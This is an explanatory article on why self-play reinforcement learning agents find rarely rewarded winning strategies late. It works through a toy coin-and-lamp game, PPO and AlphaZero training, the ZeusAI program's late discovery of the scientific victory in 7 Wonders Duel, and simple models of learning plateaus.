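# Sparse rewards and the late discovery of winning strategies in self-play training

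## Self-play and rewards that come only at the end

In self-play, a game-playing program trains by playing against copies or past versions of itself and adjusting its play according to the results. Self-play is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, credit self-play with strategies beyond human expertise in Go, chess, poker and several video games. They also warn that training can settle on strategies that fall short of the best available.

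The weakness takes a particular form in games with more than one way to win. A program may improve over many thousands of games against itself without using one of those ways, then fairly suddenly start winning with it. The usual explanation is that the reward is "sparse", a word that covers two quite different situations.

### A game with an easy and a hard way to win

In a simple game invented for illustration, two players alternate turns until each has had ten. On each turn, a player either takes a coin or lights a lamp. A player who lights ten lamps beats one who does not. Otherwise, the player with more coins wins, and a dice roll settles ties.

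The rules therefore contain two win conditions: holding more coins, and having ten lamps alight. Coins are the easy way to win because each one slightly improves a player's chances, whereas lamps count only once all ten are alight. Nine lamps and one coin is close to the worst hand in the game, although a person who has read the rules sees at once that ten lamps beat any number of coins.

The agent is the program that plays. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives each possible move a probability in each position. An untrained policy might give coin and lamp a probability of one half each in every position. The reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, so one player's gain is the other's loss (a zero-sum game). Every move before the end earns 0, which Plaat (2020) describes in *Learning to Play* as the common choice for board games.

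The last basic term is the value estimate, the network's prediction of the game's result from a given position. A value of 0 means even chances, and +0.8 means a 90% chance of winning. The prediction assumes that play continues under the current policy. Suppose a player has lit nine lamps and has one turn left. Under the untrained policy, the player lights the tenth lamp and wins half the time, and otherwise takes a coin and almost certainly loses, so the value is about 0. Under a policy that takes coins 90% of the time, the value of the same position is about −0.8. That estimate is accurate for this agent, even though a competent player would win from the same position.

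### Making the moves of won games more likely

One family of training methods, the policy-gradient methods, works directly on the policy. The agent plays a batch of games against itself. An update then raises the probability of moves that led to good results and lowers the probability of moves that led to bad ones, and the agent plays a new batch with the changed policy. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give the most common form of the update. Written as an average over the $N$ moves in a batch, it is

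$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i).$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's parameters, and $\pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability that the policy gave to move $a_i$ in position $s_i$. The gradient term is the direction in which to shift the parameters to make that move more likely. The advantage $A_i$ sets the size and sign of the shift. It measures how much better the outcome was than the value estimate predicted. In its simplest version, it is the result minus the value estimate, so a win from an even position gives +1, a win from a position valued at +0.8 gives +0.2, and a loss from that position gives −1.8.

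Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is the policy-gradient method that Schulman and colleagues introduced in that paper. It makes several passes over each batch, which often changes the policy destructively if nothing limits the updates. PPO therefore limits how much the training objective can gain from changing the ratio between a move's new probability and its old one. With a typical setting of 0.2, increasing the probability of a move that did well stops improving the objective once the ratio passes 1.2. If the move started at 10%, raising its probability above 12% brings no further gain until the agent has played fresh games.

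PPO usually estimates the advantage from the value estimates along the way as well as from the final result. The building block is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where $V(s_t)$ is the value estimate for the position at step $t$, $r_t$ is the reward at that step and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. In a game with no reward before the end and no discounting, $\delta_t$ for every move but the last is simply the change in the predicted result. Add these changes up from a given move to the end of the game and everything in the middle cancels, which leaves the result minus the value estimate again. PPO can give the nearer changes more weight than the distant ones. A move then earns credit mainly when the predicted result rises soon after it, and the network can only predict a rise that it has already learned to expect.

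In the invented game, an untrained agent that opens with a coin wins 58.7% of its games against an untrained opponent. If it opens with a lamp, it wins 41.3%. The average reward is about +0.17 for the coin and −0.17 for the lamp, so the update favours coins on nearly every turn. These percentages include the one game in 512 in which nine more lamps follow the first. The update is correct, because a coin is the better opening move given how the agent will play the rest of the game.

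After some rounds of this, the agent might take coins 90% of the time and beat its untrained self in about 98% of games. Its chance of lighting ten lamps in a game would fall from one in 1,024 before training to one in ten billion.

### The AlphaZero loop

In the other training loop, the network guides a search that chooses each move. The best-known version is AlphaZero, which DeepMind applied to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a single network that takes a position and outputs a probability for each move, $\mathbf{p}$, and a value estimate, $v$.

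Before each move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations by simulating one line of play after another. In training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. It favours moves with a high prior (the probability the policy assigned to the move before the search examined it), a high average value so far, and few visits. The network evaluates the new position, and the search averages that value into every move along the line. If a simulation reaches the end of the game, the search uses the actual result instead of the network's estimate.

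When the simulations are finished, the search has visited some moves far more often than others. The program picks its move at random in proportion to these visit counts, and stores the proportions, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, as a training target. If 600 of 800 simulations began with a coin and 200 with a lamp, the target for that position is 75% coin and 25% lamp. At the end of the game every position in it also receives the result $z$, which is +1, 0 or −1 for the player to move. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

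$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term is small when the value estimate matches the result of the game. The second is small when the policy matches the visit counts, and the third keeps the parameters from growing large. The updated network guides the search in the next games, which produce new visit counts and results for the next update.

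The result of the game therefore affects the policy less directly than it does in PPO. It directly changes only the value estimate, which guides later searches, and those searches set the policy's targets. A move from a lost game can still gain probability if it ranked highly in the search.

This arrangement helps the lamp player near the end of the game. With nine lamps lit and one turn left, the search reaches the end after a single move. Under the rules, choosing the lamp wins and choosing the coin almost always loses, so nearly all the visits go to the lamp, even if the program has never won with lamps before. At the opening move, however, 800 simulations cover only a small part of the tree, because a complete game has twenty moves with two options at each, which makes 2^20 possible games, a little over a million. Most lines stop well before the end, at positions where the program has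 only the network's estimate.

### Two senses of "sparse"

In the textbook sense, a reward is sparse if it is zero at almost every step. The invented game, chess and Go all have sparse rewards in this sense, because the reward comes only once, after the last move. *Sequence Modeling of Temporal Credit Assignment for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the standard explanation of why this is a problem, that it takes a lot of data to learn how early moves contributed to a final win or loss. Plaat makes a similar point about policy gradients, that the more steps there are between a move and the reward, the less reliable the reward is as a measure of the move.

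A late reward is a noisy measure of how good an early move was, but averaging over many games reduces the noise. In a thousand games between untrained players, around 500 open with a coin and 500 with a lamp. The gap between the two openings' win rates, 58.7% and 41.3%, is more than five times its standard error. A thousand games are therefore enough to find out which opening does better on average, even though nineteen more moves follow before anyone receives a reward.

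The same thousand games would contain about two in which either player lit ten lamps. Once the agent takes coins 90% of the time, this happens in about two games in ten billion. The reward is sparse here in another sense, because one particular strategy almost never earns it. Every game gives the winner +1 and the loser −1, and the network trains on all of these rewards, but almost none of them involve lighting ten lamps.

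*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes sparse rewards from delayed ones, which it describes as often confused in the literature. Delay is the number of steps between an influential action and its outcome. Sparsity means that actions hardly affect the outcome except in a few rare instances, for example because only a specific sequence of actions reaches the goal. The survey measures this influence by how much knowing an action changes the prediction of the final return, under the policy that makes this change largest. If even that maximum is close to zero, the task is sparse.

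By that measure the invented game as a whole is not sparse, since a single opening coin raises the chance of winning from 50% to almost 59%. The measure describes a whole task, but for a game with several win conditions it helps to assess sparsity for one strategy and one policy at a time. An agent that lit lamps on 90% of its turns would complete the set in 35% of its games, so the reward for lamps would not be sparse for that agent. Under the same rules, the reward can be sparse for an agent that rarely lights lamps, because training has given it a different policy.

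This is how *Learning to Play 7 Wonders Duel Without Human Supervision* (Paolini, Moreschini and colleagues, 2024) could blame a "very sparse reward" for the late discovery of one of the board game's three ways to win, although nearly every training game ended with a reward of +1 or −1.

### Discovery, checkpoints and ratings

Discovery is the point in training at which a strategy's use rises clearly above its chance level and the strategy begins to win games. An agent that plays at random will eventually stumble on almost anything. The chance level for ten lamps under the untrained policy is one game in 1,024, so a few such wins early in training are luck. The victory share, the fraction of games won through a given win condition, is a natural quantity to watch.

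A viable strategy is one that wins often enough against strong opponents to be worth using in some games. The ten-lamp strategy easily meets this standard because nothing in the rules lets the opponent interfere. If a player could spend a turn blowing out one of the other's lamps, whether the strategy was viable would depend on how often good opponents did so and how many coins it cost them. Most real games are more like this second version.

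To follow this over time, researchers save checkpoints, copies of the agent from particular moments in training. Checkpoints can also serve as opponents. In AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero, the best player so far generated all the self-play games, and a new player replaced it only after beating it by a margin of 55%. Silver and colleagues dropped that test for AlphaZero, which always generates games with its latest parameters.

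A rating summarizes a player's results against a pool of opponents as one number. In the Elo system, which comes from chess, the difference between two players' ratings predicts the score between them. A player rated 200 points higher has an expected score of about 76%, with a draw counting as half a win. Ratings are meaningful only within the pool of players whose games produced them.

That restriction matters for the coin-taking agent. It would earn a high rating in a pool of its own earlier checkpoints, but it would lose almost every game against an opponent that lights a lamp on every turn.

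## How ZeusAI found the scientific victory in 7 Wonders Duel

The rules of 7 Wonders Duel, a two-player board game from 2015, allow something like the ten-lamp strategy. Paolini and colleagues built a program called ZeusAI to play the game, and it played about 100,000 games before it made real use of that strategy. Almost everything known about the case comes from the program's builders, who described it in a short paper in 2024 and have since added results on posters and a website.

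### The three win conditions

Each player builds a city by taking cards from a shared layout. Some cards lie face up and some face down, and a player can take only a card that no other card covers. The game has three such layouts, called ages. On each turn, a player takes one card, then pays its cost to add it to the city, uses it to build a "wonder" (a powerful building drafted before the first age), or discards it for coins. Brown and grey cards supply resources, yellow cards give trading advantages, blue and purple cards give points, red cards give military power, and green cards carry scientific symbols.

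The player with the most points after the three ages wins a civilian victory. The game ends immediately if a player pushes a pawn along a track to the opponent's capital, which is a military victory, or collects six different scientific symbols, which is a scientific victory.

A player who ends the last age with five different symbols is one short of a scientific victory. The game is then decided on points, and that player has used turns and resources on green cards instead of blue ones.

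A partial collection of science symbols still earns something. Whoever collects two identical symbols picks a progress token, which gives a permanent bonus or a one-time effect. But the second symbol of a pair doesn't count toward the scientific victory, which requires six different symbols. A player with five different symbols and no pair has earned no token, although one more new symbol would win the game. A player with three pairs has taken six green cards and earned three tokens, yet holds only three different symbols. One token, Law, counts as a new symbol itself and, according to Repos Production's *FAQ 7 Wonders Duel*, makes the set of six easier to collect. The players lay out only five of the ten tokens at the start, so Law is on the table in about half of all games.

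Unlike in the lamp game, the opponent can also interfere. Both players take cards from the same layout, so a player who sees the other getting close to six symbols can often take the decisive card and discard it for coins. The game has no hidden information or bluffing, but the face-down cards add chance, so a missing symbol may turn up late or when the opponent can take it first.

### How ZeusAI trained

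ZeusAI follows the AlphaZero loop but changes the search and the network. The search has to account for chance, because a move may turn over a face-down card. In training games, it keeps at most 11 possible outcomes for any such move. The network is a transformer, the type used in today's language models, and the final version has about 92 million parameters. It takes in a position as a set of components, such as cards, wonders and tokens, each paired with its location.

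Paolini and colleagues gave the network no description of what the components do. It has to learn from games which symbol each green card carries and which cards share the same one. As with the tenth lamp, the search can find a win that is one symbol away without this knowledge, but when the win is further away, the search depends on what the network has learned about incomplete sets. The developers regard having to learn each element separately as a limit of their method, and ZeusAI's *FAQ* lists games with many such elements among those probably beyond it.

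Before starting self-play, the team generated 35,000 games with three simple rule-based policies. The first picked moves at random but preferred not to discard. The second tried to build random green cards and the third tried to build random red cards, and both otherwise behaved like the first. The team then trained the part of the network that estimates values to predict the final result from every position in these games. The part that proposes moves learned nothing directly from them.

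From then on ZeusAI generated its own games, running up to 1,000 simulations before each move. About every 3,000 games, the team retrained the network on the positions from roughly the latest 100,000 games. ZeusAI played about 420,000 self-play games, with about 140 rounds of retraining. Paolini and colleagues estimate that a person would need nine years to play that many games in real time on Board Game Arena, a board game website.

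*ZeusAI*, a pair of posters by Paolini, Moreschini and colleagues for a 2026 games festival in Bologna, shows how search changed the program's preference in a position the team analysed later. The choice was between discarding a red card and building a grey resource card. During the search, the preference for the discard rose from 8% to 64%, while the preference for the grey card fell from 62% to 31%. The estimated chances of winning were close, at 61% and 59%, so a small difference in estimated value can be enough for ZeusAI to overturn its first preference. The search could in principle also favour a green card that the policy would normally ignore, but only if the value estimates gave some value to an incomplete set of symbols.

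### The change at about 100,000 games

Paolini and colleagues plotted how the self-play games ended, and which player won, against the cumulative number of games. ZeusAI learned quickly to exploit the advantage of moving first. That advantage is large, with the first player winning 66.8% of 10,000 self-play games generated after training. Every game also provides some information about the advantage, however the game ends.

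The scientific victory took about 100,000 games to appear as a viable strategy, or about 33 rounds of retraining, a quarter of the way through the run. Paolini and colleagues attribute the delay to sparse reward. The figure of 100,000 is best read as approximate, because they put "discovered" in quotation marks and give no threshold for it, such as a given percentage of games won by science.

They add that they stopped being able to beat ZeusAI consistently when it made this discovery, and felt confident that it had reached a competent level. Part of this comes from their own games against the program, but they give no scores and do not state how strong they are as players. The rest is an inference that seems reasonable up to a point, because a person who collects scientific symbols should easily beat an agent that has not learned what five of them are worth. But Paolini and colleagues do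 not report that they had been winning by science before the change, so the two events may have coincided for some other reason, such as a general improvement in ZeusAI's play.

Another plot tracks ZeusAI's preference for each wonder over training. Before the first age, the players draft wonders in two groups of four. In each group, one player picks first and last, and the other picks second and third. A wonder scores 100% if it is picked first, 50% if second or third, and 0% if last. The Pyramids and the Great Lighthouse became less preferred over training, which Paolini and colleagues attribute to ZeusAI learning to exploit wonders with more strategic benefits. On the posters, they also point out a slow rise for the Mausoleum. Scores must average 50% within each group, so one wonder can fall just because others have risen. The plot is good evidence that ZeusAI's priorities kept shifting,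 but it does not link those shifts to science in particular.

A plot on the 2026 posters shows how often players obtained each progress token in the training games. Strategy, which helps with military wins, and Law, which helps with scientific ones, both became more popular as ZeusAI learned to pursue those victories. Law's rise is consistent with ZeusAI having discovered the scientific victory, because the token counts as one of the six symbols needed to win that way. But players earn tokens mainly by pairing green cards, so an agent that builds more green cards will pick up more tokens of every kind. The rise could therefore reflect a preference for Law, a greater number of pairs, or both. A token can also become more popular because the agent has improved at the rest of the game. Paolini and colleagues remark, for example, that Theology, which adds an extra turn to wonders, can be extremely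 powerful but takes more skill to use well.

In *ZeusAI paper*, a thread on the Board Game Arena forum, giovep (2024) presented the plots of victory types and wonders on behalf of the ZeusAI team. A player who said he was generally in the top 150 replied that the findings matched his own understanding very strongly. His one small reservation was that he had come to prefer the wonder Piraeus to the Temple of Artemis, while ZeusAI slightly but constantly prefers the Temple. He suspected that they might differ because he often plays weaker opponents and tries to reduce variance against them.

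### Whether sparse reward explains the delay

The explanation is plausible, given the rules. A set of different symbols earns no token until it contains a pair, and doesn't win the game until it contains six different symbols. A comparison with the military victory, the other way to win outright, in the same run also supports the explanation. The opening data included games by a policy that chased red cards and by one that chased green cards, and the network, search and retraining schedule were the same for both routes to victory. Paolini and colleagues nevertheless single out only the scientific victory as a late discovery. Something specific to science probably mattered, and the obvious candidate is the need for six different symbols, since a military victory requires enough military power but no particular assortment.

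Paolini and colleagues report no repeated runs and no ablations, which are reruns with one ingredient removed or changed. From a single run, we can't tell whether 100,000 games is typical for this setup. Another run with different random numbers might have taken 40,000 or 250,000.

The effect of the opening games was worth testing. They included play by a policy that sought out green cards, so the network may have seen scientific victories before self-play began. If it saw many, a lack of rewarded examples is a less likely explanation for the late discovery, at least at the start. But that policy built green cards at random, without looking for different symbols, and may have lost most of its games on points. In that case, the network would have learned to associate green cards with losing. Paolini and colleagues do not report how many opening games ended in a scientific victory.

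The other is the length of the training window. Retraining used roughly the latest 100,000 games, which is about as long as the delay. If the 35,000 opening games counted towards the window, they all stayed in it until ZeusAI had played 65,000 games of its own, and the last of them dropped out at 100,000. In that case, the discovery came at about the time the network stopped training on rule-based play if the reported figure counts only self-play games, or at about the time the opening games started to leave the window if the figure includes them.

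This may be a coincidence, but a long window could still slow the spread of a new strategy by diluting new games with older ones. If science accounted for 20% of wins in a new batch of 3,000 games, those 600 games would make up only 0.6% of the window at the next retraining. Ten batches at the same rate would bring the share to 6%. But a long window also keeps a rare scientific win in the training data for about 33 rounds, whereas a short one would discard it almost at once, so the net effect is unclear. Paolini and colleagues do not examine whether the opening games or the window affected the delay.

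The program also changed during the run. The 2024 paper mentions transformers of different sizes but gives dimensions only for the final one. On the posters, a curve of ZeusAI's estimated Elo rating during training is coloured by network size and number of search simulations. A larger network or a deeper search could have made the scientific victory easier to find, regardless of the reward. The paper does not date these changes, so it does not rule out that one came shortly before the discovery.

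Finally, green cards take resources to build. An agent that manages its resources badly may be unable to build six of them in time, even if it values them correctly. In that case, ZeusAI would have had to learn to run a city competently before it could win by science. This would also explain why the discovery coincided with the improvement that the developers noticed in their own games. This explanation is compatible with the sparse-reward one, since poor resource management is one reason an agent would rarely collect six symbols, but it suggests a different remedy.

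Other researchers cannot easily settle these questions because the team has not released the code, which it says would make cheating on Board Game Arena easy. However, according to ZeusAI's home page, *7 Wonders Duel as no human plays it*, the developers have submitted a paper that describes in detail how they built the program.

### ZeusAI against people

The evidence that ZeusAI became a strong player is much better than the evidence that it was already strong after 100,000 games. It played about 320,000 more training games after discovering the scientific victory. In matches, it also runs up to 5,000 simulations per move and always plays the most visited move, while in training it runs up to 1,000 and chooses its move partly at random.

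After training, ZeusAI played 10,000 games against itself. These games show the role science had come to have in its strategy. The comparison figures come from games between good players on Board Game Arena.

| Win condition | ZeusAI against itself | Good human players |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian | 61.7% | 58.0% |
| Scientific | 21.4% | 25.6% |
| Military | 16.9% | 16.4% |

The resemblance is striking for a program that never trained on human games, and it makes a passing phase of self-play an unlikely explanation for ZeusAI's scientific victories. It is weaker evidence of skill, because players of very different strength could produce similar shares. The shares also understate the role of science in a game, because they leave out threats that the opponent stops by giving something up. On the posters, Paolini and colleagues observe that ZeusAI takes green and red cards partly to pressure the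 opponent, not only to win a scientific or military victory.

Between January and April 2024, ZeusAI played best-of-five matches against three of the top players on Board Game Arena. It won two, 3–2 and 3–1, and lost the other 2–3. It was also leading 18–6 in a separate series against one of the three when Paolini and colleagues wrote their paper. According to the 2026 posters, ZeusAI also won 70% of a 50-game series against Arrigo II, whom many consider the best player in Italy and one of the best in the world.

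| Games | Won by ZeusAI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Three best-of-five matches | 8 of 14 (57%) | 33% to 79% |
| Separate series against one of the three players | 18 of 24 (75%) | 55% to 88% |
| All games in the 2024 paper | 26 of 38 (68%) | 53% to 81% |
| Series against Arrigo II | 35 of 50 (70%) | 56% to 81% |

The 26 wins in 38 games suggest that ZeusAI was better than these opponents, but the size of its advantage is quite uncertain. The interval also treats every game as an independent test against the same sort of opponent, although at least 24 of the 38 games were against one person. The match against each of the three players, taken alone, is compatible with ZeusAI being somewhat weaker than that player. The posters do not make clear whether the 50 games against Arrigo II include the earlier series of 24. If they do, the two results overlap and should not count as separate confirmation.

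The largest body of evidence is more than 900 games against selected players. From these, Paolini and colleagues estimate that ZeusAI would have an Elo rating above 800 on Board Game Arena, where the best human players of the base game rarely exceed 650. Under the standard Elo formula, a 150-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 70%, which agrees well with the series against Arrigo II. The rating is the developers' own estimate, and the posters do not list the opponents or the individual results. The separate Elo curve for the training run is based only on ZeusAI's games against itself and cannot be compared with human ratings.

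The live demonstrations at the Bologna festival are weaker evidence because ZeusAI played mostly against visitors who volunteered. It won 18–1 in 2025 and 18–3 in 2026, though the 2026 score includes a 2–1 win over D1EGO84, a Board Game Arena champion.

Paolini and colleagues offer another, less convincing argument for ZeusAI's strength. The first player won 66.8% of ZeusAI's self-play games, against 55.7% of 605 games between humans, and in 2024 they took this gap as further support for the view that ZeusAI plays better than people. Stronger players may well make more of an early advantage, but the same gap would appear if ZeusAI were weak when moving second, because it plays both sides in self-play. Their 2026 posters also describe a first-player win rate of about 67% as in line with games between experts, which fits poorly with the human figure they used in 2024.

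They also used ZeusAI to design a fairer version of the game, in which the second player decides who picks first in each wonder draft. ZeusAI estimated that the first player would win about 55% of games under this rule. In 12 tournaments between expert players, the first player won 52% of 353 games. This is a useful but weak outside check on ZeusAI's value estimates, because the margin of error is about five percentage points either way and the result would also fit a perfectly balanced game.

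ZeusAI still makes mistakes, and its developers have documented one in detail. In a game between giovep, a member of the ZeusAI team, and a player called the_jokerS90, ZeusAI recommended that giovep build the Hanging Gardens wonder. With best play from both sides, that move gives the_jokerS90 a 21 in 56 chance (37.5%) of forcing a military victory. If giovep instead builds both available wonders and then a red card, the Siege Workshop, the chance falls to 11 in 56 (about 20%). The_jokerS90 had almost no prospect of winning on points, so these figures are roughly giovep's total risk of losing. The mistake was in handling a military threat, and it came long after the developers had seen ZeusAI master the scientific victory. One position cannot give an error rate, but it shows that ZeusAI can use all three win conditions regularly and still misplay one of them badly.

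## Why a rarely rewarded strategy takes so long to learn

An agent usually has to complete a strategy by chance before its rewards can show that the strategy wins. The time this takes is easy to calculate. After the first success, learning can stay slow for a long time and can even move the agent away from the strategy. The small models below illustrate this, but they leave out tree search and assume a fixed opponent, so they can't be used to predict when ZeusAI should have found the scientific victory.

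### Waiting for the first success

If a strategy succeeds by chance with probability $q$ per game, the first success takes $1/q$ games on average, and the probability of no success in $N$ games is $(1-q)^N$. With $q$ = 1/100,000, the average wait is 100,000 games, and a run of that length has a 37% chance of containing no success. Half of all runs would have their first success within about 69,000 games, but one in twenty would still have none after 300,000. Two runs with identical settings can therefore have their first success at very different times by chance.

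Long plans have a low $q$ because the probabilities of their individual choices multiply. If success needs $k$ choices, each made with probability $p$, then $q = p^k$. For six choices at 10% each, $q$ is one in a million, so the average wait for a success is a million games. Tripling $p$ to 30% makes success 729 times as likely and cuts the average wait to about 1,400 games.

The formula assumes that the agent makes each choice independently. If an agent instead makes each of the six choices half the time in one game out of ten and rarely in the others, for the same average of 10%, it completes the plan about once in 640 games rather than once in a million. An agent that sticks to a plan for a whole game will complete long plans far more often than one that mixes its moves turn by turn, even if both make the same moves equally often overall.

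### Why one success is not enough

Suppose a single parameter $\theta$ controls all six choices through a logistic policy, $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, and completing the plan adds $R$ to the chance of winning. For now, failed attempts cost nothing. The expected gain is $Rp^k$, and since $p$ changes with $\theta$ at the rate $p(1-p)$, the gradient is

$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\,Rp^k = Rk\,p^k(1-p).$$

The factor $p^k$ is the chance of success again. With $R$ = 0.5, $k$ = 6 and $p$ = 0.1, the gradient is 0.0000027.

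That is an average, and a real agent learns from batches. With 1,000 games per batch, about 999 batches in every 1,000 contain no success and leave $\theta$ unchanged. With a step size of 1, a batch with one success raises $\theta$ by 0.0027, which takes $p$ from 10% to about 10.02%. The expected wait for the next success then falls from a million games to roughly 985,000.

With a larger step, the agent would learn more from its one success, but it would also learn more from games it won by luck with bad moves. PPO usually stops rewarding an increase in a move's probability once that probability has risen by a fifth. Even if one batch raised the probability of each of the six choices from 10% to 12%, the chance of completing the plan would only rise from one in a million to about three in a million.

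### Flat for a long time, then steep

If the updates are small, $\theta$ changes almost continuously, and $p$ follows the equation

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = Rk\,p^{k+1}(1-p)^2,$$

where $t$ counts updates with a step size of 1. While $p$ is small, the last factor is close to 1. Integrating from the starting probability $p_0$ then gives

$$\frac{1}{p_0^k} - \frac{1}{p^k} = Rk^2 t.$$

Once $p$ is well above $p_0$, the term $1/p^k$ hardly matters, so the time to take off is about

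$$T \approx \frac{1}{Rk^2 p_0^k}.$$

Since $1/p_0^k$ is the average wait for a first success, anything that lengthens that wait lengthens the take-off in the same proportion. The $k^2$ factor shortens the take-off because a success reinforces all $k$ choices at once, and a 1% rise in $p$ raises the chance of completing the plan by about $k$%. If each choice had its own parameter, one factor of $k$ would disappear and the six-choice plan would take six times as long.

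For the example, the formula gives about 56,000 updates. Keeping the factor $(1-p)^2$ raises this to about 72,000 and gives the following curve.

| Updates | Probability of each choice | Chance of completing the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1 in a million |
| 30,170 | 11% | 1.8 in a million |
| 46,440 | 12% | 3 in a million |
| 64,630 | 15% | 11 in a million |
| 70,410 | 20% | 64 in a million |
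| 71,750 | 30% | 0.07% |
| 71,920 | 50% | 1.6% |
| 71,950 | 90% | 53% |

For the first 98% of the time, the agent completes the plan in fewer than 64 games in a million. Its completion rate then rises from 0.07% to more than 50% in about 200 updates. The reward, learning rule and step size stay the same throughout, so the rate can rise suddenly without a change in any of them. An agent that started with a 30% probability of making each choice in the plan would need only those last 200 updates.

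### Sudden learning in language models

Curves of this shape also appear outside games. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter language model to write programs for Manufactoria, a puzzle in which the player routes robots according to coloured tape. They used an invented programming syntax so that the model could not have seen solutions before. Before this training, the model solved none of the puzzles in the family they studied most closely, even with 128 attempts at each.

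The model did not improve when it was rewarded only for fully correct programs. The training method compares several attempts at the same puzzle, so if all of them fail, there is no difference to learn from. Sun and colleagues therefore began with partial credit for each test that a program passed, then switched to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 steps after the switch, fewer than 1% of programs passed every test. Each step used 48 puzzles with 16 attempts at each, so the model wrote almost 350,000 programs in this period. The success rate then jumped, and the model eventually solved essentially all the puzzles in the family.

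On a harder family of puzzles, the model never wrote a fully correct program, even with partial credit. On a different task, simulating bouncing balls, the original model already had some successes, and the all-or-nothing reward was enough from the start. The success rate stayed near zero until about step 200, then rose to around 70%.

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) give a theory of this pattern in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*. They study a small transformer that must apply a series of operations in the right order and is rewarded only for a correct final answer. The model can already carry out each operation but has to learn which one to apply next. They prove that beyond a critical number of steps, the gradient at the start of training is exponentially small in the length of the problem. Supervised training does not have this barrier because it corrects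 every intermediate step.

The theory also covers training on a mix of short and long problems. If the problems at each difficulty level are much longer than those at the last, the model masters one level, then gets almost no reward on the next for a long time before mastering it quickly. In the theory, these plateaus are much shorter when the levels are closer together. The paper's multiplication experiments show a similar contrast, with steady progress when the number of digits increases in small steps and long plateaus when there are large gaps.

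The logistic model and this theory explain the end of a plateau differently. In the logistic model, progress comes only from rare successes at the plan itself. In Huang and colleagues' theory, successes at shorter problems keep improving the same attention weights, which makes the long problem learnable. Managing resources could have been such a shorter problem for ZeusAI. A flat curve followed by a steep one fits either account, so the shape alone cannot show which is right.

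### What failed attempts cost

So far, trying and failing has been free. In most games it isn't, because a player who pursues one plan gives up moves that would have served another. Let a failed attempt reduce the chance of winning by $c$, and let $m$ be the agent's chance of completing the plan once it has started. Starting changes the chance of winning by

$$mR - (1-m)c,$$

which is positive only when $m > c/(R+c)$. With $R$ = 0.5 and $c$ = 0.1, the agent must complete at least one attempt in six to break even. If completion takes six more choices, it must already make each of them about 74% of the time. Below that level, learning discourages the first move of the plan, as it did with the opening lamp.

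The threshold is high in the lamp game. Against an opponent who takes a coin on every turn, an agent that also takes ten coins wins half the time on the dice roll. If it opens with a lamp, it can no longer match ten coins, so it wins only by lighting the other nine lamps. Both $R$ and $c$ are therefore 0.5, and opening with a lamp is worthwhile only if the agent has at least an even chance of finishing. To have that chance, it must light a lamp with a probability of about 93% on each remaining turn. In 7 Wonders Duel, $c$ would be the points and resources that a player gives up for green cards, minus whatever those cards provide along the way.

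This creates a feedback loop. Let $s$ be the probability of starting the plan, with its own logistic parameter. The agent's expected gain from the plan is $s[m(R+c)-c]$, and the gradient for the six later choices is

$$s(R+c)k\,p^k(1-p).$$

How often the agent starts the plan limits how fast its later choices improve. While $m$ is below the threshold, the agent learns to start the plan less often, so it practises the later choices less and $m$ takes longer to reach the threshold.

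A penalty for failure can greatly delay learning. Suppose that the agent starts the plan half the time and makes each later choice with probability 30%. With no penalty, the probability of each later choice passes 74% in fewer than 400 updates. With $c$ = 0.1 and the same reward $R$ for completing the plan, the probability of starting first falls below one in a million, and the later choices take more than 20 million updates to reach the same level. This calculation uses exact average gradients; an agent learning from ordinary batches would in practice have stopped trying the plan.

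The last steps of a plan are easier to learn than the first. An agent that has lit nine lamps has already put in most of the effort, so lighting the tenth is clearly right. But it reaches that position only by making the earlier choices, and their value depends on whether it finishes the plan.

### Policies that settle on a worse action

Most neural-network policies choose among many moves using a softmax, which extends the logistic policy to more than two options. Each action $a$ has a score $\theta(a)$, and its probability is $e^{\theta(a)}$ divided by the sum of the same expression over all actions. For a single decision with known rewards, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, write the gradient for each score as

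$$\pi(a)\,\bigl(r(a) - \bar r\bigr),$$

where $\pi(a)$ is the action's probability, $r(a)$ its reward and $\bar r$ the policy's average reward. An excellent action with a probability near zero therefore receives an update near zero.

If the gradients are exact, the policy provably still reaches the best action eventually. The gap between its reward and the best possible reward shrinks at least as fast as $1/(c_{\min}^2 t)$, where $c_{\min}$ is the lowest probability the policy gives the best action during training. If that probability falls to 1%, the guarantee is 10,000 times weaker than if it had stayed near 1.

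An example with three actions shows how slow learning can be. The actions have rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy starts by choosing them with probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%. The first two actions both gain, but the second gains more than four times as fast because the policy tries it more often. Once the policy has moved most of its probability to the second action, the best action has only a small advantage and is rarely tried. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) reports that ordinary policy gradient then needs more than 7,000 iterations to move away from the second action. If the starting probabilities of the first two actions are swapped, the policy reaches the best action quickly, as Mei and colleagues showed in 2020.

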